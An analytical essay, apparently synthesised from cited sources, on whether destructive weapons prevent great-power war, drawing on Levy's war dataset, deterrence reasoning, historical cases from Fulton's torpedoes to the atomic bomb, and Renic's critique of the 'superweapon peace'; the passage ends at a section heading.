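# Superweapons and the myth of technological peace: does new military technology prevent great-power war?

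## What the question means: great powers, superweapons and three ways a weapon could reduce war

Great-power war is war between the strongest states of an era. The two world wars are the best-known examples. For about two centuries, inventors, officers and politicians have claimed that some new weapon would end such wars, because nobody would dare to fight against it or because nobody could hope to win. In *War Stars*, a history of this idea in American culture, Franklin (1988) describes how the airman Billy Mitchell used newsreels and magazines to promote air power as a weapon for peace. The best evidence for the claim comes from nuclear weapons, since the leading powers have not fought one another since 1945, with the Korean War as a disputed exception. Scholars call this period the long peace.

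Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, is one of the two scholars who matter most to the argument. He wrote his doctoral dissertation in the 1970s on military power, alliances and technology as causes of great-power war. In *War in the Modern Great Power System* (1983), he identified the great powers since the late fifteenth century and listed their wars.

Neil Renic, a researcher at the Centre for Military Studies in Copenhagen, published the article *Superweapons and the Myth of Technological Peace* in November 2022. According to a notice from the centre, CMS (2022), he argues that the "superweapon peace", the belief that radically destructive weapons bring peace by raising the cost of war, is a utopian ambition that legitimises the use of those weapons.

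### Great powers and the wars between them

In the dataset *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, Levy (1994) uses several criteria to define a great power. The state must have high military capability compared with others and be able to send force beyond its borders, or threaten to. It must play a large part in international politics, especially in security, and other states must see it as a great power.

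These tests are hard to apply. A book appendix titled *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers* sorts the usual criteria into power, geographic reach and status, and identifies problems with each. Austria-Hungary and Japan, for instance, rarely had ambitions beyond their home regions, yet all four of the scholarly lists that the appendix compares include them. Status is harder still to apply, because researchers can often recognise it only after the event, from how a state behaved. A great power, then, is one of the few strongest states of its time, able to project force beyond its borders and treated as a great power by the others, though any list of great powers involves some judgement.

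A great-power war has at least one great power on each side. The American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan were not great-power wars, because no great power fought openly on the other side.

Levy's dataset also includes only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, which excludes long conflicts with little combat. The codebook of the *Historical Conflict Dataset*, which uses a similar threshold, defines battle deaths as deaths of armed personnel in combat or from wounds and disease caused by the war. It excludes civilians.

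An article in Military Strategy Magazine objects that any such line is arbitrary because a conflict with 999 deaths is not counted, so wars could be becoming more frequent but smaller while the data show them disappearing. The exclusion of civilians matters at least as much here. Civilians would be most of the dead in a nuclear attack on cities, so the standard measure of a war's severity would leave out most of the deaths.

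The Korean War of 1950–53 is well above the threshold, and American and Chinese troops fought each other in it. Whether it was a great-power war depends on whether China was a great power at the time. In the lists in the appendix, George Modelski counts China as a great power from 1945, Levy from 1949, and J. David Singer and Melvin Small from 1950. Kenneth Waltz never includes China, and he treats the United States and the Soviet Union as the only great powers of the Cold War.

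Levy himself has counted great-power wars in different ways. His list in *Theories of General War* includes China as a great power from 1949, which would make the Korean War a great-power war. Levy (2002), in *War and Peace*, a later survey of the field, counts three great-power wars in the twentieth century and "arguably none" since the Second World War. A note adds that the total would be five if one classed China as a great power before the Korean War and included the short Soviet-Japanese war of 1939. If Korea counts, the long peace starts in 1953, and a great-power war broke out five years after the first atomic bombs were used.

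General war is a narrower category. Levy prefers the term because it has fewer connotations than "hegemonic", "global" or "world" war, which other writers use to mean much the same thing. A general war involves most or all of the great powers and decides who leads the system. Levy's definition requires at least one side to have a real chance of a victory that would make it the new leading power, or at least bring down the existing one. He also sets a minimum intensity, measured in battle deaths relative to Europe's population. Only ten of the 64 great-power wars on his list qualify.

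The Korean War does not, whatever one decides about China, because it left American leadership in place. The article in Military Strategy Magazine criticizes much of the research on the disappearance of major war for explaining only why there has been no new world war. Most of those explanations are compatible with a limited war between two great powers.

A superweapon is a weapon that people believe is so destructive or so superior that it changes whether wars are fought, not only how. The definition includes belief because a government can avoid or enter a war based on what it thinks a weapon will do, before anyone has tested it in battle.

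People also hope for different things from destructive weapons and superior ones. Fraser (2020), a literary scholar, describes the nuclear device as the fulfilment of an old dream, "a technology suited to coercive diplomacy and little else", whose value lies in the threat. With superior weapons, the hope is victory, and a book extract in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) warns that owners of superweapons come to think themselves invincible. The label "superweapon" has since been applied to more than the bomb. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a study of regulatory debates, finds that people portray both military AI and nuclear weapons either as apocalyptic superweapons or as indispensable to national survival.

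### Rarer, less deadly, and because of the weapon

People who say that a weapon "brings peace" may mean that it makes war rarer, that it makes war less deadly, or that the weapon, rather than something else, caused such a change. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

Levy's survey reports that great-power wars became steadily less frequent over five centuries while wars became more severe. A weapon that halves the number of wars but triples the deaths in each makes war rarer and raises total deaths by half. This problem is most acute with nuclear weapons, because a single failure of deterrence could kill more people than decades of peace had saved. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the history of the bomb, notes that nuclear weapons are perceived to reduce the frequency of war, but argues that relying on them is a recipe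 for catastrophe in the long run.

It is hard to establish why there has been no general war since 1945. Military Strategy Magazine groups the explanations into six categories: weapons of mass destruction, the spread of democracy, multilateral institutions, economic integration, international law and anti-war norms. Several of these developed over the same decades, so the absence of war doesn't show which of them caused it. Levy raises a similar problem with theories that attribute the Cold War's stability to its having only two dominant powers. That arrangement coincided with nuclear weapons, so a researcher who looks only at the Cold War cannot separate their effects. The magazine also argues that major wars come perhaps once or twice a century and follow no regular pattern. If so, several decades without one are weaker evidence than they seem that something is preventing war.

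The dispute continues. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued that a ban on nuclear weapons would risk unrestrained great-power war. Wilson (2024) replied by comparing the belief that these weapons had made world war impossible to the hippies' faith in a new society filled with peace.

### Three routes to peace

Most claims for peaceful weapons rest on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect more loss than gain. A simple calculation shows where a weapon can enter. Let *p* be a state's chance of winning, *V* the value of victory, *C* the cost of fighting and *S* the value of leaving things as they are. Attack looks worthwhile when

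*pV* − *C* > *S*.

Suppose a state values victory at 100 and peace at 20, has a 60 per cent chance of winning, and would lose 30 by fighting whatever the outcome. Attacking then has an expected value of 30 (60 per cent of 100, minus 30), which is more than the value of peace, so the state has a reason to fight. Real governments don't calculate this precisely, and they misjudge every term, but the calculation helps to distinguish the three ways a weapon could reduce war.

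**War becomes too destructive for everyone.** If the losses from fighting rise from 30 to 50, attacking yields only 10, which is less than peace yields. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union drew back from a war that could have destroyed them both.

This route requires second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. A state that keeps its whole nuclear arsenal at a few known airfields might lose it in one morning, and an attacker who expects that has little reason to fear retaliation. Missile submarines are the standard way to secure this capability, because an enemy cannot easily find them all at once. When both sides have it, neither can avoid retaliation by striking first.

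The threat must also be believable. Military Strategy Magazine argues that the horror of nuclear weapons weakens them as a deterrent, because a liberal democracy would struggle to justify using them first or in response to a small provocation. According to the magazine, the authorities in Moscow and Beijing built their own deterrents and put more effort into revolutionary wars in the developing world.

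**Attack becomes futile.** The weapon lowers the attacker's chance of winning. If that chance falls to 40 per cent and the cost stays at the original 30, attacking again yields 10 and peace is the better choice. In the 1890s the financier Ivan Bloch argued that modern rifle fire had made assaults on entrenched troops so hopeless that war between the great powers could no longer serve any purpose.

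In theory, this is the most attractive of the three routes because the defender doesn't have to threaten anyone's cities. But according to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), defence had a greater advantage in Europe from 1648 to 1789 than from the French Revolution to 1914, yet wars were more common in the earlier period.

**One power becomes too strong to challenge.** The Strategy Bridge's *Technological Optimism and the Imagined Future* recounts that after the Gulf War of 1991, the United States seemed to have a technological lead in conventional warfare that no rival could match. Such a lead cuts a challenger's chance of winning to, say, 10 per cent, which turns the expected result of an attack into a loss of 20. But the leader, with a 90 per cent chance of winning, can expect a gain of 60 from attacking. Peace by dominance therefore depends on what the dominant state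 wants, and on whether its rivals will accept its growing lead without acting to stop it.

### Two routes to war

A weapon can cause war by rewarding whoever strikes first. Take the state that was deterred by a cost of 50, for which attack was worth 10 and peace 20. Suppose that being struck first would cut its chance of victory to 30 per cent, for an expected loss of 20. As long as it expects peace to last, it has no reason to attack. Once it believes that the other side is about to attack, it must choose between striking first, for an expected gain of 10, and being struck first, for an expected loss of 20.

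An attack on these grounds is pre-emptive, meaning that a state attacks because it believes its enemy is about to. Such wars seem to be rare. Levy's survey cites work by Dan Reiter that finds only two, the First World War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967.

In the nuclear version of this fear, called "use it or lose it," a government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike may fire them while it can. Kroenig, a political scientist, doubts that this is a likely path to war, because a government would have to deliberately choose its most dangerous and damaging option, and according to mainstream deterrence theory, governments tend to avoid such choices. His objection concerns deliberate decisions, so it is weaker when leaders act on a false alarm and think missiles are already on their way.

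A weapon can also shift power so fast that a rival prefers to fight early. A state fights a preventive war when it attacks now because it expects to be weaker, relative to a rival, later. In the same example, the state that valued peace at 20 may foresee that a stronger rival will cut its share to 5. War today, worth 10, then looks better than waiting. The rival could promise not to press its advantage, but it has no way to bind itself to that promise once it has become strong. Theorists call this the commitment problem.

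A pre-emptive attacker expects to be attacked within hours or days, whereas a preventive attacker may fear a threat that is years away, from a rival with no plan to attack. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Reiter counts the First World War among his cases of pre-emption, but a standard interpretation is that Germany was also fighting a preventive war in 1914 against Russia's rising power.

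Levy's clearest case of military action driven almost entirely by a coming shift in power is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Even there, he doubts that the shift would have been enough without existing hostility, since Israel would probably not have bombed an Egyptian reactor.

The Iraqi case shows that the effect of a nuclear arsenal depends on its stage of development. While it is being built, it gives a rival a motive for preventive attack. When it is new, small and exposed, it gives both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis. It offers the protection its builders wanted only once enough of it could survive an attack.

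## The belief that terrible weapons will end war, and Neil Renic's criticism of it

The hope that a weapon will end war is centuries older than the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, attributes it to inventors from the seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle to Alfred Nobel. They thought they could banish war, or at least restrain it, by building something so horrible that no one would dare to use it. The weapons they proposed had little in common, but the reasoning was usually the same:

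1. The weapon makes war cost more than any victory could be worth.
2. The leaders who decide on war know this beforehand.
3. They can control escalation, so a crisis or a small war does not grow into the war that nobody wants.
4. Therefore they abstain from war.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if peace is better than a ruinous war. A state that expects a rival to overtake it may doubt that peace is better.

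### Fulton's cure for navies

In *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions* (1810), the American engineer Robert Fulton offered Congress a weapon that he thought would abolish navies. He had already built a practical submarine, the *Nautilus*, and had spent years trying to sell underwater weapons to France and then Britain. His "torpedoes" were what sailors now call mines. One type, a copper case holding 100 pounds of gunpowder, was anchored below the surface and exploded when a passing ship struck its lever. The crew of a rowing boat would attach another type to an enemy ship with a harpoon, and a clockwork timer would set it off under the hull.

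Fulton believed that nations attacked one another on the basis of "a calculation on their power to enforce their will", and he wanted to change that calculation. An 80-gun warship cost 400,000 dollars and carried 600 men. The same number of men could row 50 torpedo boats, which he priced at 24,300 dollars with all their weapons. He thought a single explosion under the keel would sink the ship, so no commander would risk his vessel against these boats and fleets would become useless. He called navies a "political disease" and torpedoes the "effectual cure". Since rowing boats could not cross an ocean for conquest, he expected the new weapon to protect harbours and narrow seas without creating a new tyranny.

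Fulton had some evidence. In October 1805, off the English coast near Deal, he floated 180 pounds of powder under an anchored brig, the *Dorothea*. The explosion broke the ship in two, and twenty seconds later only fragments were left on the surface. By Fulton's account, Earl St Vincent, a British admiral, called the prime minister a fool for encouraging "a mode of war which they who commanded the seas did not want".

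Congress voted 5,000 dollars to test Fulton's torpedoes against a defended ship. *Torpedo War* (Sharp, 2017) describes the trial, held in New York's East River that autumn. The crew of the brig USS *Argus* hung a weighted net in front of the bow, floated spare booms around the hull and suspended iron weights and grapnels to sink any boat that came close. Fulton's men never got through. He complained that he had had one torpedo boat and eight bad oarsmen, and that the navy had not told him how it planned to defend the ship. The official observers concluded that the system was "too imperfectly demonstrated" for the government to rely on.

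Fulton's argument failed at its premise about cost, because the ship's crew defeated the weapon with equipment that came mostly from the ship's own stores. According to the Australian National Maritime Museum's *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions*, a catalogue entry on the pamphlet, Robert Whitehead later solved the problems of propulsion and steering that had defeated Fulton, and the torpedo did transform naval warfare. But navies adopted it and continued to operate. Thomas Jefferson, who liked the invention, had predicted in a March 1810 letter to Fulton, quoted by Sharp, that torpedoes would protect cities but that "there will still be navies" to plunder commerce on the high seas. A century later, German submarines used torpedoes to sink merchant ships.

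### Firepower and the cost of industrial war

Richard Gatling, who patented his hand-cranked rapid-fire gun in 1862, had the more modest hope that it would make war less deadly, not that it would prevent war. In a letter of 1877, he recalled seeing the wounded and sick come home from the American Civil War. He had reasoned that if one man with a machine could do the work of a hundred, armies could be much smaller, and fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease. This depended on generals using the gun to reduce the size of their armies. Instead, they added the guns without cutting troops, and the armies of 1914 were larger than any Gatling had seen.

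Alfred Nobel, the Swedish manufacturer of dynamite and smokeless powder, claimed late in life that he had been trying to make war so horrifying that the world would unite to ban it, according to The Diplomat's *Alfred Nobel, Technology, and the End of War*. He told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that civilised nations would recoil from war once two armies could annihilate each other in a second. Hiram Maxim, who invented the first practical single-barrel machine gun, held similar views.

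The First World War severely tested this idea. The new weapons were as terrible as Nobel had hoped, but they killed over months and years rather than in a second, which left governments time to believe that the next offensive would be decisive. Horror eventually led to bans, but only on particular weapons. According to The Diplomat, chemical and biological agents came to be seen as uniquely shameful, while war itself continued. Armies could also protect their troops against gas, so part of the restraint in using it may reflect its limited value on the battlefield.

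The Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch made the most careful version of the argument. His six-volume study of future war appeared in 1898, and an abridged English edition, *Is War Now Impossible?*, followed in 1899. Bloch argued that the range and rate of fire of modern rifles and artillery would force soldiers to dig in. Attackers would suffer enormous losses crossing open ground, and neither side could win quickly. The war would therefore become a long contest between economies, ended by famine, bankruptcy and revolution. Bloch thought that war between great powers was still physically possible but would be suicidal.

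Bloch's forecast of the fighting was remarkably good. Trench lines ran across France by the end of 1914, around nine million soldiers died in the war, and the Russian, German, Austro-Hungarian and Ottoman empires collapsed. If he expected the prospect of such destruction to prevent the war, he was wrong. His premise that war would be ruinous held, but the premise that leaders would know this mostly did not. Some commanders feared a long war, but military plans depended on an early decision, and many officers believed that determined infantry could still carry a position. Leaders also had poor control over how the conflict spread. In 1914 a dispute between Austria-Hungary and Serbia drew in most of Europe within about a week of the first declaration of war. Bloch's account also left out the possibility that a government might fear peace just as much as war, as Germany's did because it expected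 Russia to grow stronger.

Norman Angell, a British journalist, reached a similar conclusion from economics rather than weapons. In *The Great Illusion* (1910) he argued that a modern country's wealth lay in credit and trade, which a conqueror would destroy in trying to seize them, so victory could no longer pay. He claimed that war was futile, and he spent years trying to persuade governments of this because they didn't yet understand it. People often misremember him as having said, just before war broke out, that it had become impossible. The war of 1914 showed that leaders could lack the knowledge on which the argument for peace depended, even when that knowledge was publicly available, but it did not refute his economics.

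### Peace imposed by a single owner

Novelists of the same decades imagined a weapon that only one side would possess. Following Franklin, Latiff (2022) connects this fiction in *Urges to violence* with a widespread American faith in technological genius and national destiny. His example is Stanley Waterloo's novel *Armageddon* (1898), whose hero wants "the controlling nations" to build up so much destructive power that no one can question it.

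*The 19th-century origins of nuclear deterrence* (Fraser, 2020) describes several other stories with this plot. In Frank Stockton's *The Great War Syndicate* (1889), a "motor-bomb" can destroy a city in one blast, and other countries submit to Britain and the United States and begin teaching English in their schools. In Roy Norton's *The Vanishing Fleets* (1907), the United States builds radioactive weapons called "peacemakers" after a Japanese surprise attack, and the president then imposes a treaty that freezes the world's borders. In Jack London's 1910 story, the most extreme of these, aircraft drop plague on China until everyone there is dead, and the surviving nations promise never to use such methods against each other.

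In these stories the weapon makes war unbearable for everyone except its owner. Their writers assumed that the owner's monopoly would last and that its subjects would rather obey than resist. H. G. Wells was less trusting. In *The World Set Free* (1914), technology does make war impossible, but only after atomic bombs have exploded in what he called the "fumbling hands" of the combatants.

Fraser argues that such fiction shaped the people who later made nuclear policy. On his way to the Potsdam conference in 1945, Harry Truman showed a journalist ten lines from Tennyson's "Locksley Hall" on a worn piece of paper that he said he had carried since 1910. In those lines, a war fought by "airy navies" leads to a "parliament of man". Fraser also thinks Truman probably read London's story, because it appeared in a magazine to which he subscribed, but this is conjecture, and the evidence for the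 subscription is a letter from 1913. There is better evidence for the physicist Leo Szilard, who ordered a copy of Wells's novel for the library of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, though this doesn't establish that the novel changed what he did.

### The bomber and the bomb

Between the world wars, the aeroplane took the role that the novelists had given to imaginary weapons. The Italian general Giulio Douhet argued in *The Command of the Air* (1921) that no defence could stop a mass of bombers, and that civilians under bombardment would soon force their governments to give in. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the British parliament in 1932 that the bomber would always get through. Some people took this as a reason to disarm, while others, such as Billy Mitchell in the United States, presented air power as a way to keep the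 peace.

Fear of bombing made British and French leaders more cautious in the crises of the late 1930s, but it did not stop Hitler. A weapon that frightens only one side can make war more likely, because the other side learns that threats work. Once war came, the effects of bombing also differed from those Douhet had described. Radar and fighters led to heavy losses among the attackers, and the populations of London, Hamburg and Berlin endured raids that he had expected to break them. Bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in Germany and Japan without producing the quick, decisive result that was supposed to justify it. Roland lists strategic bombing among the many weapons that once looked irresistible.

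The atomic bomb seemed to fulfil the old prediction that terrible weapons would end war. Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States at the UN's new atomic energy commission, declared in 1946 that the search for "the absolute weapon" had "reached fruition in this country". Fraser interprets this as a hope that the only nuclear power would set the terms of the peace and eventually ban the weapon, since resisting that country would be national suicide.

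The monopoly ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the Korean War began within a year. Weaker states under threat looked for a bomb of their own or for other ways to resist. Fraser cites the political scientist Robin Markwica, who argues that leaders under coercion act on anger, pride and humiliation as well as fear. By 1955 the Canadian statesman Lester Pearson was describing a "balance of terror" between nuclear-armed states.

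### Renic's criticism

According to CMS, Neil Renic's criticism of the "superweapon peace" covers non-nuclear weapons as well as nuclear ones. This matters because defenders of nuclear deterrence usually begin in 1945, with the one weapon that great powers have not used against each other since. If the nuclear case is one of a series, it has to be judged alongside the mines, machine guns and bombers whose promoters were just as confident.

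Renic's word "utopian" fits the older claims well. Fulton expected a rowing boat with a harpoon to free the seas, and Nobel expected explosives to bring about a general ban on war. Both expected an invention to eliminate a political problem. The criticism is weaker against the claim that a weapon only makes war somewhat less likely, for some time, between certain states.

His other charge is that the belief legitimises the use of the weapons, even though the believers say they want nobody ever to use them. Fulton's arguments show how someone who sees a weapon as an instrument of peace can treat killing with it as a contribution to peace. He admitted that blowing up a ship with all her crew was barbarous, but argued that if torpedoes prevented the bombardment of cities, "the invention must be humane", and that an enemy who sailed into a mined harbour after a warning would be to blame for the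 deaths.

The superweapon stories contain a similar argument, because somebody usually has to use the weapon once to teach everyone else a lesson. In May 1945 the committee that chose targets for the atomic bomb decided that the first explosion should be "sufficiently spectacular for the importance of the weapon to be recognized". A senior officer in the project had already dismissed a demonstration in the desert because observers would be disappointed. Fraser attributes these decisions to a faith that spectacular violence would end the war and deter later ones. The committee's wording is also consistent with the simpler aim of shocking Japan into surrender.

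*Advocating Weapons, War, and Terrorism* (Hill, 2018), a study of how people argue for weapons, gives Renic some independent support. Hill examines the belief that technology will annihilate humanity and is also its only means of survival. He calls this "Technē's Paradox", from the Greek word for skilled craft, and argues that it leads people to keep developing, producing and deploying weapons in the name of security. The chapter "Humane, All Too Humane" covers Amos Fries, an American general who campaigned for chemical weapons.

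It is harder to show that talk of peace changed what governments did. The United States might well have dropped the bomb in 1945 without any theory of lasting peace, and its navy rejected Fulton's weapons despite his theory that they would bring one. Governments had ordinary military reasons for wanting most of these weapons. The historical record supports a narrower version of Renic's charge, that the promise of peace made it easier to justify weapons and sometimes their use.

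### Whether nuclear weapons are the exception

The best reply to Renic is that the earlier failures prove little about nuclear weapons, because assumptions that proved false for earlier weapons may be true of nuclear weapons. Roland, who takes a bleak view of the earlier record, thinks there is growing evidence that the hydrogen bomb may be "the long-sought war-stopper".

Nuclear weapons may be an exception, partly because they can do so much damage. One thermonuclear weapon can destroy a city within minutes, which is close to what Nobel had in mind, and there is no defence against a large attack comparable to the nets around the *Argus*. Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles in 1983, but Latiff, who worked on the programme as an officer, recalls that scientists widely considered it a fantasy.

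Leaders also know in advance how destructive a nuclear war would be. In 1914, a minister had to accept a long technical argument about rifle fire to understand what a war would be like, and his own generals might tell him the argument was wrong. After Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the tests that followed, leaders no longer needed such an argument.

The premise about control is the doubtful one. Leaders who know that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe have a strong reason to stop a crisis from growing, but they may not be able to. Robert Kehler, a former commander of American nuclear forces whom Fraser quotes, says it is "far too simplistic" to give nuclear weapons sole credit for preventing major war, but he finds compelling evidence that they have limited the scope and scale of conflict. His claim is about restraint so far, and Renic could accept much of it without agreeing that the weapons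 bring peace.

The other difficulty is that a state relying on nuclear deterrence has to assume that, for as long as the weapons exist, neither a technical surprise nor a single bad decision will end it. Fraser cites Steven Pinker's remark that a peace resting on nuclear weapons would be "a fool's paradise". Roland gives the much older example of chariots, which dominated the battlefields of the Near East for centuries. About 5,000 of them fought at Kadesh in 1275 BCE, but within a hundred years they had lost their dominance, and historians still disagree about why. If deterrence fails, the nuclear weapons will still be there, along with the plans and justifications for using them.

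### From horror to inevitability

According to The Diplomat, few people now claim that future weapons will make war too terrible to consider, because development has shifted from greater destruction to greater speed and accuracy. The new hope is that war will be so quick and precise that it hardly hurts anyone, which the magazine considers equally false.

Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about military AI in *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a collection of short essays. They argue that AI seems inevitable in war partly because governments, armed forces and companies keep telling stories that make it seem so, and that these stories make experiments in war zones look normal and help to speed up escalation. As in Renic's account, a prediction about technology makes a political choice look like a necessity, although the promise of AI is usually superiority or control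 and only sometimes peace.

One of the essays explains why such beliefs survive disappointment. Marijn Hoijtink argues that the military enthusiasm for experimentation is largely immune to failure, because its supporters treat each failure as a lesson for the next attempt. Fulton reacted to the *Argus* trial in much the same way, blaming bad oarsmen and a lack of practice. Elke Schwarz, another contributor, argues that predictions that AI will save or destroy humanity give authority to the technology executives who make them, since people who claim to know the future can also claim to know what must be done. Her argument would hold even if AI systems became as powerful as those executives expect, so it isn't evidence about how powerful the systems will be.

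Jon Lindsay's essay bears most directly on the old argument that war will end once weapons make it too destructive. Many people hope that AI will make decisions about war more rational by removing anger and pride. Lindsay replies that automated systems still depend on people to set their goals, choose their targets and decide to use them, so better prediction makes human judgment more important. In the *Iliad*, his example, Achilles has the best armour a god can make, but the course of the war depends on whether he is too angry to fight.

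## How often great powers have fought since 1495

Anyone who credits nuclear weapons with keeping the peace has to assume that the great powers would otherwise have fought again. Scholars estimate how likely such a war was from the record of earlier wars. For the period before 1816, they rely heavily on Jack Levy's list of wars in *War in the Modern Great Power System*.

### Levy's list of wars

Levy explains in the book's introduction that he needed a new list because the Correlates of War project, the standard dataset in political science, begins in 1816 and contained fewer than ten wars between great powers, too few for statistical work. It also begins with the most peaceful century in modern history, which makes whatever followed look like a rise in violence. Studying how technology affects war also requires data from centuries when technology was simpler and changed slowly. Older lists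 by Quincy Wright, Pitirim Sorokin and others went further back, but Levy found Wright's rules for including a war too legalistic and the others' unclear.

Levy's book covers 1495 to 1975. For the wars before 1816, he drew on monographs, encyclopedias and journals. He recorded how long each war lasted, how many great powers fought in it and how many people died in battle. He did not examine causes because he thought scholars had to identify and measure the wars before they could explain them.

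Goldstein reprints the whole list in *Data Analysis 3*. It has 119 wars involving at least one great power, and great powers fought on both sides in 64 of them. The table below sorts those 64 by the century they began in. The death figures cover only the great powers' own forces.

| Period | Great-power wars begun | Median battle deaths | Deadliest war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 27 | 24,000 | Ottoman War, 1537–47 (97,000) |
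| 1600–1699 | 17 | 108,000 | Last phase of the Thirty Years' War (1.15 million) |
| 1700–1799 | 10 | 76,000 | War of the Spanish Succession (1.25 million) |
| 1800–1899 | 5 | 180,000 | Napoleonic Wars (1.87 million) |
| 1900–1975 | 5 | 955,000 | Second World War (12.9 million) |

Levy's main finding, based on these figures, is that great-power wars became rarer and more severe. In the sixteenth century they were almost constant. Goldstein counts only three years of peace between 1511 and 1606, which on Levy's dates are 1520, 1548 and 1584. In the 98 years from 1816 to 1913, great powers fought each other in only eight. The wars also became shorter, but their peak annual death toll rose from between 10,000 and 20,000 in the sixteenth century to about 100,000 in the age of Louis XIV and about two million in the world wars.

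Some of the decline comes from how Levy codes the wars. Levy treats the Ottoman Empire as a great power until 1699, so he counts its wars with the Habsburgs before that date but not its many later wars with Russia. Eleven of the 27 wars in the first row were against the Ottomans, as were four of the 17 in the second. Levy also counts the Thirty Years' War as four wars. Without the Ottoman wars, and with the Thirty Years' War counted once, the five totals become 16, 10, 10, 5 and 5. They still decline, but less steeply and in two steps. The medians for the last two rows are based on only five wars each, so one doubtful case can change them a lot.

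Most of the decline in the frequency of great-power wars had happened by 1815, when armies still fought with muskets and smoothbore cannon, so the nuclear bomb did not cause it. But the decline did not continue smoothly up to 1945. Four great-power wars began between 1914 and 1939, as many as in the century after Napoleon. Someone who thinks the bomb helped prevent great-power war after 1945 can reasonably reply that the decline had stopped, or even reversed, just before the bomb arrived.

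Goldstein suggested that a new era might have begun around 1945, with even fewer great-power wars, each shorter and more severe than any before. That pattern would continue the long trend, and it also matches what people feared from a nuclear war.

### The view from 1912

People have misread trends like these before. Levy (2012) illustrated this in an online discussion of a forecast for 2030 by imagining what well-informed bloggers would have written in August 1912. The following year, he and William Thompson published a version in which the optimists sit on a panel.

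Optimists about peace had a good case in 1912. Europe's great powers had not fought one another for 41 years, since the Franco-Prussian War ended in 1871, and had not fought a general war for 97 years. Since 1815 they had fought only four wars with one another: the Crimean War, the war of 1859 over Italian unification, the Austro-Prussian War and the Franco-Prussian War. These lasted eight or nine months on average, and only the Crimean War lasted more than a year. The typical war was killing fewer soldiers than before, and civil wars had become half as frequent in four decades. The only war between European states in the previous thirty years, between Greece and Turkey in 1897, had lasted thirty days.

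Just before the First World War, observers could have cited reasons to expect peace besides the numbers. The powers had settled crises over Morocco in 1905, Bosnia in 1908 and Agadir in 1911 without fighting, which gave leaders confidence that they could settle the next one. Some generals had called for preventive war, but statesmen such as Bismarck had refused. Britain and Germany were on better terms and traded heavily. Ivan Bloch and Norman Angell had argued that war no longer made sense.

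Two years later the First World War began. Levy thinks that trends supported optimism more strongly in 1912, in many respects, than in 2012. He still shares the modern view that a great-power war is unlikely, but he uses the story as a warning about forecasting.

The panel's view may have been defensible. Great powers had fought four wars in the 97 years before 1912, or about one every 24 years. At that rate, the chance of a new one within two years was about 8 per cent. A forecaster who gave that estimate would have been reasonable, even though war began in 1914. It would have been a mistake to treat 41 years without a great-power war as proof that the risk had gone.

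The panel's record of peace also depends on which states count as great powers. Levy counts Japan only from 1905, so his list of great-power wars leaves out the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The Correlates of War project counts Japan from 1895, which makes that conflict a major-power war that ended only seven years before the panel met. The long peace after 1945 similarly depends on whether China counted as a great power during the Korean War.

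### How surprising the long peace is

No war broke out between the leading states in the 44 years from 1945 to 1989. In 1991 Levy estimated that, given the experience of the past five centuries, the chance of a peace that long was about one in 200 (quoted in Siverson and Ward 2002, *The Long Peace*).

The estimate assumes that wars break out at random, at a constant average rate, and that one outbreak doesn't affect the next. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. If *r* is the average number of wars a year, the chance of *T* years without one is

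e^(−*rT*).

For this to equal 0.005 when *T* is 44, *r* must be about 0.12, or roughly one war every eight years. At that rate, the chance of no new war is 89 per cent in any single year and about 0.5 per cent over 44 years. Using all 64 wars on the list and all 481 years gives a slightly higher rate, 0.13, and lowers the 44-year chance to about 0.3 per cent.

But the rate of 0.12 averages periods as different as the age when the Habsburgs and Ottomans fought almost constantly and the quiet decades after Waterloo. The table applies rates from other periods in Levy's list to the 44 years ending in 1989 and the 81 years ending in 2026.

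| Baseline | Wars a year | Chance of 44 quiet years | Chance of 81 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five centuries (Levy's estimate) | 0.12 | 0.5% | 0.006% |
| 1815–1945 (8 wars) | 0.062 | 7% | 0.7% |
| 1815–1912 (4 wars) | 0.041 | 16% | 3.5% |

At the average rate of war over the five centuries, the chance of 81 quiet years is 1 in 17,000, so something must have changed. At the rate the 1912 panel knew, the chance is about 1 in 32. Choosing between these baselines requires a judgment about history. If the risk of war had already fallen by 1815 and stayed lower, using the five-century average wrongly attributes to the years after 1945 an improvement that Europe had made long before. The 1912 baseline errs in the other direction, because it comes from the most peaceful stretch of modern history and stops just before the two worst wars on the list. The years from 1815 to 1945 are probably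 the fairest comparison, and on that baseline luck alone is a poor explanation for the quiet since 1945.

Four wars also give only a rough estimate of the rate. The true rate between 1815 and 1912 could have been half the observed one, in which case the chance of 81 years without a great-power war would rise to 19 per cent.

All these figures exclude the Korean War. If it counts as a great-power war, the relevant probability is that of one or no such wars in the 81 years, rather than none. This raises the probability from 0.7 to 4 per cent at the 1815–1945 rate, and from 3.5 to 15 per cent at the 1912 panel's rate. Whether China was a great power in 1950 therefore matters almost as much as the choice of baseline.

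The assumption that outbreaks are independent is doubtful too. According to the summary of his book, Levy found that war is most likely when another war is already under way, though the effect disappears once the first war is over. Clustered wars leave longer gaps between clusters, so long periods of peace should be somewhat more common than the formula implies. Levy also found no sign that a war makes the powers less willing to fight the next one, which counts against the idea that exhaustion after 1945 explains the peace, at least as a general rule.

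Even a very small probability would show only that the rate of war had changed, not what changed it.

### Counting pairs of powers

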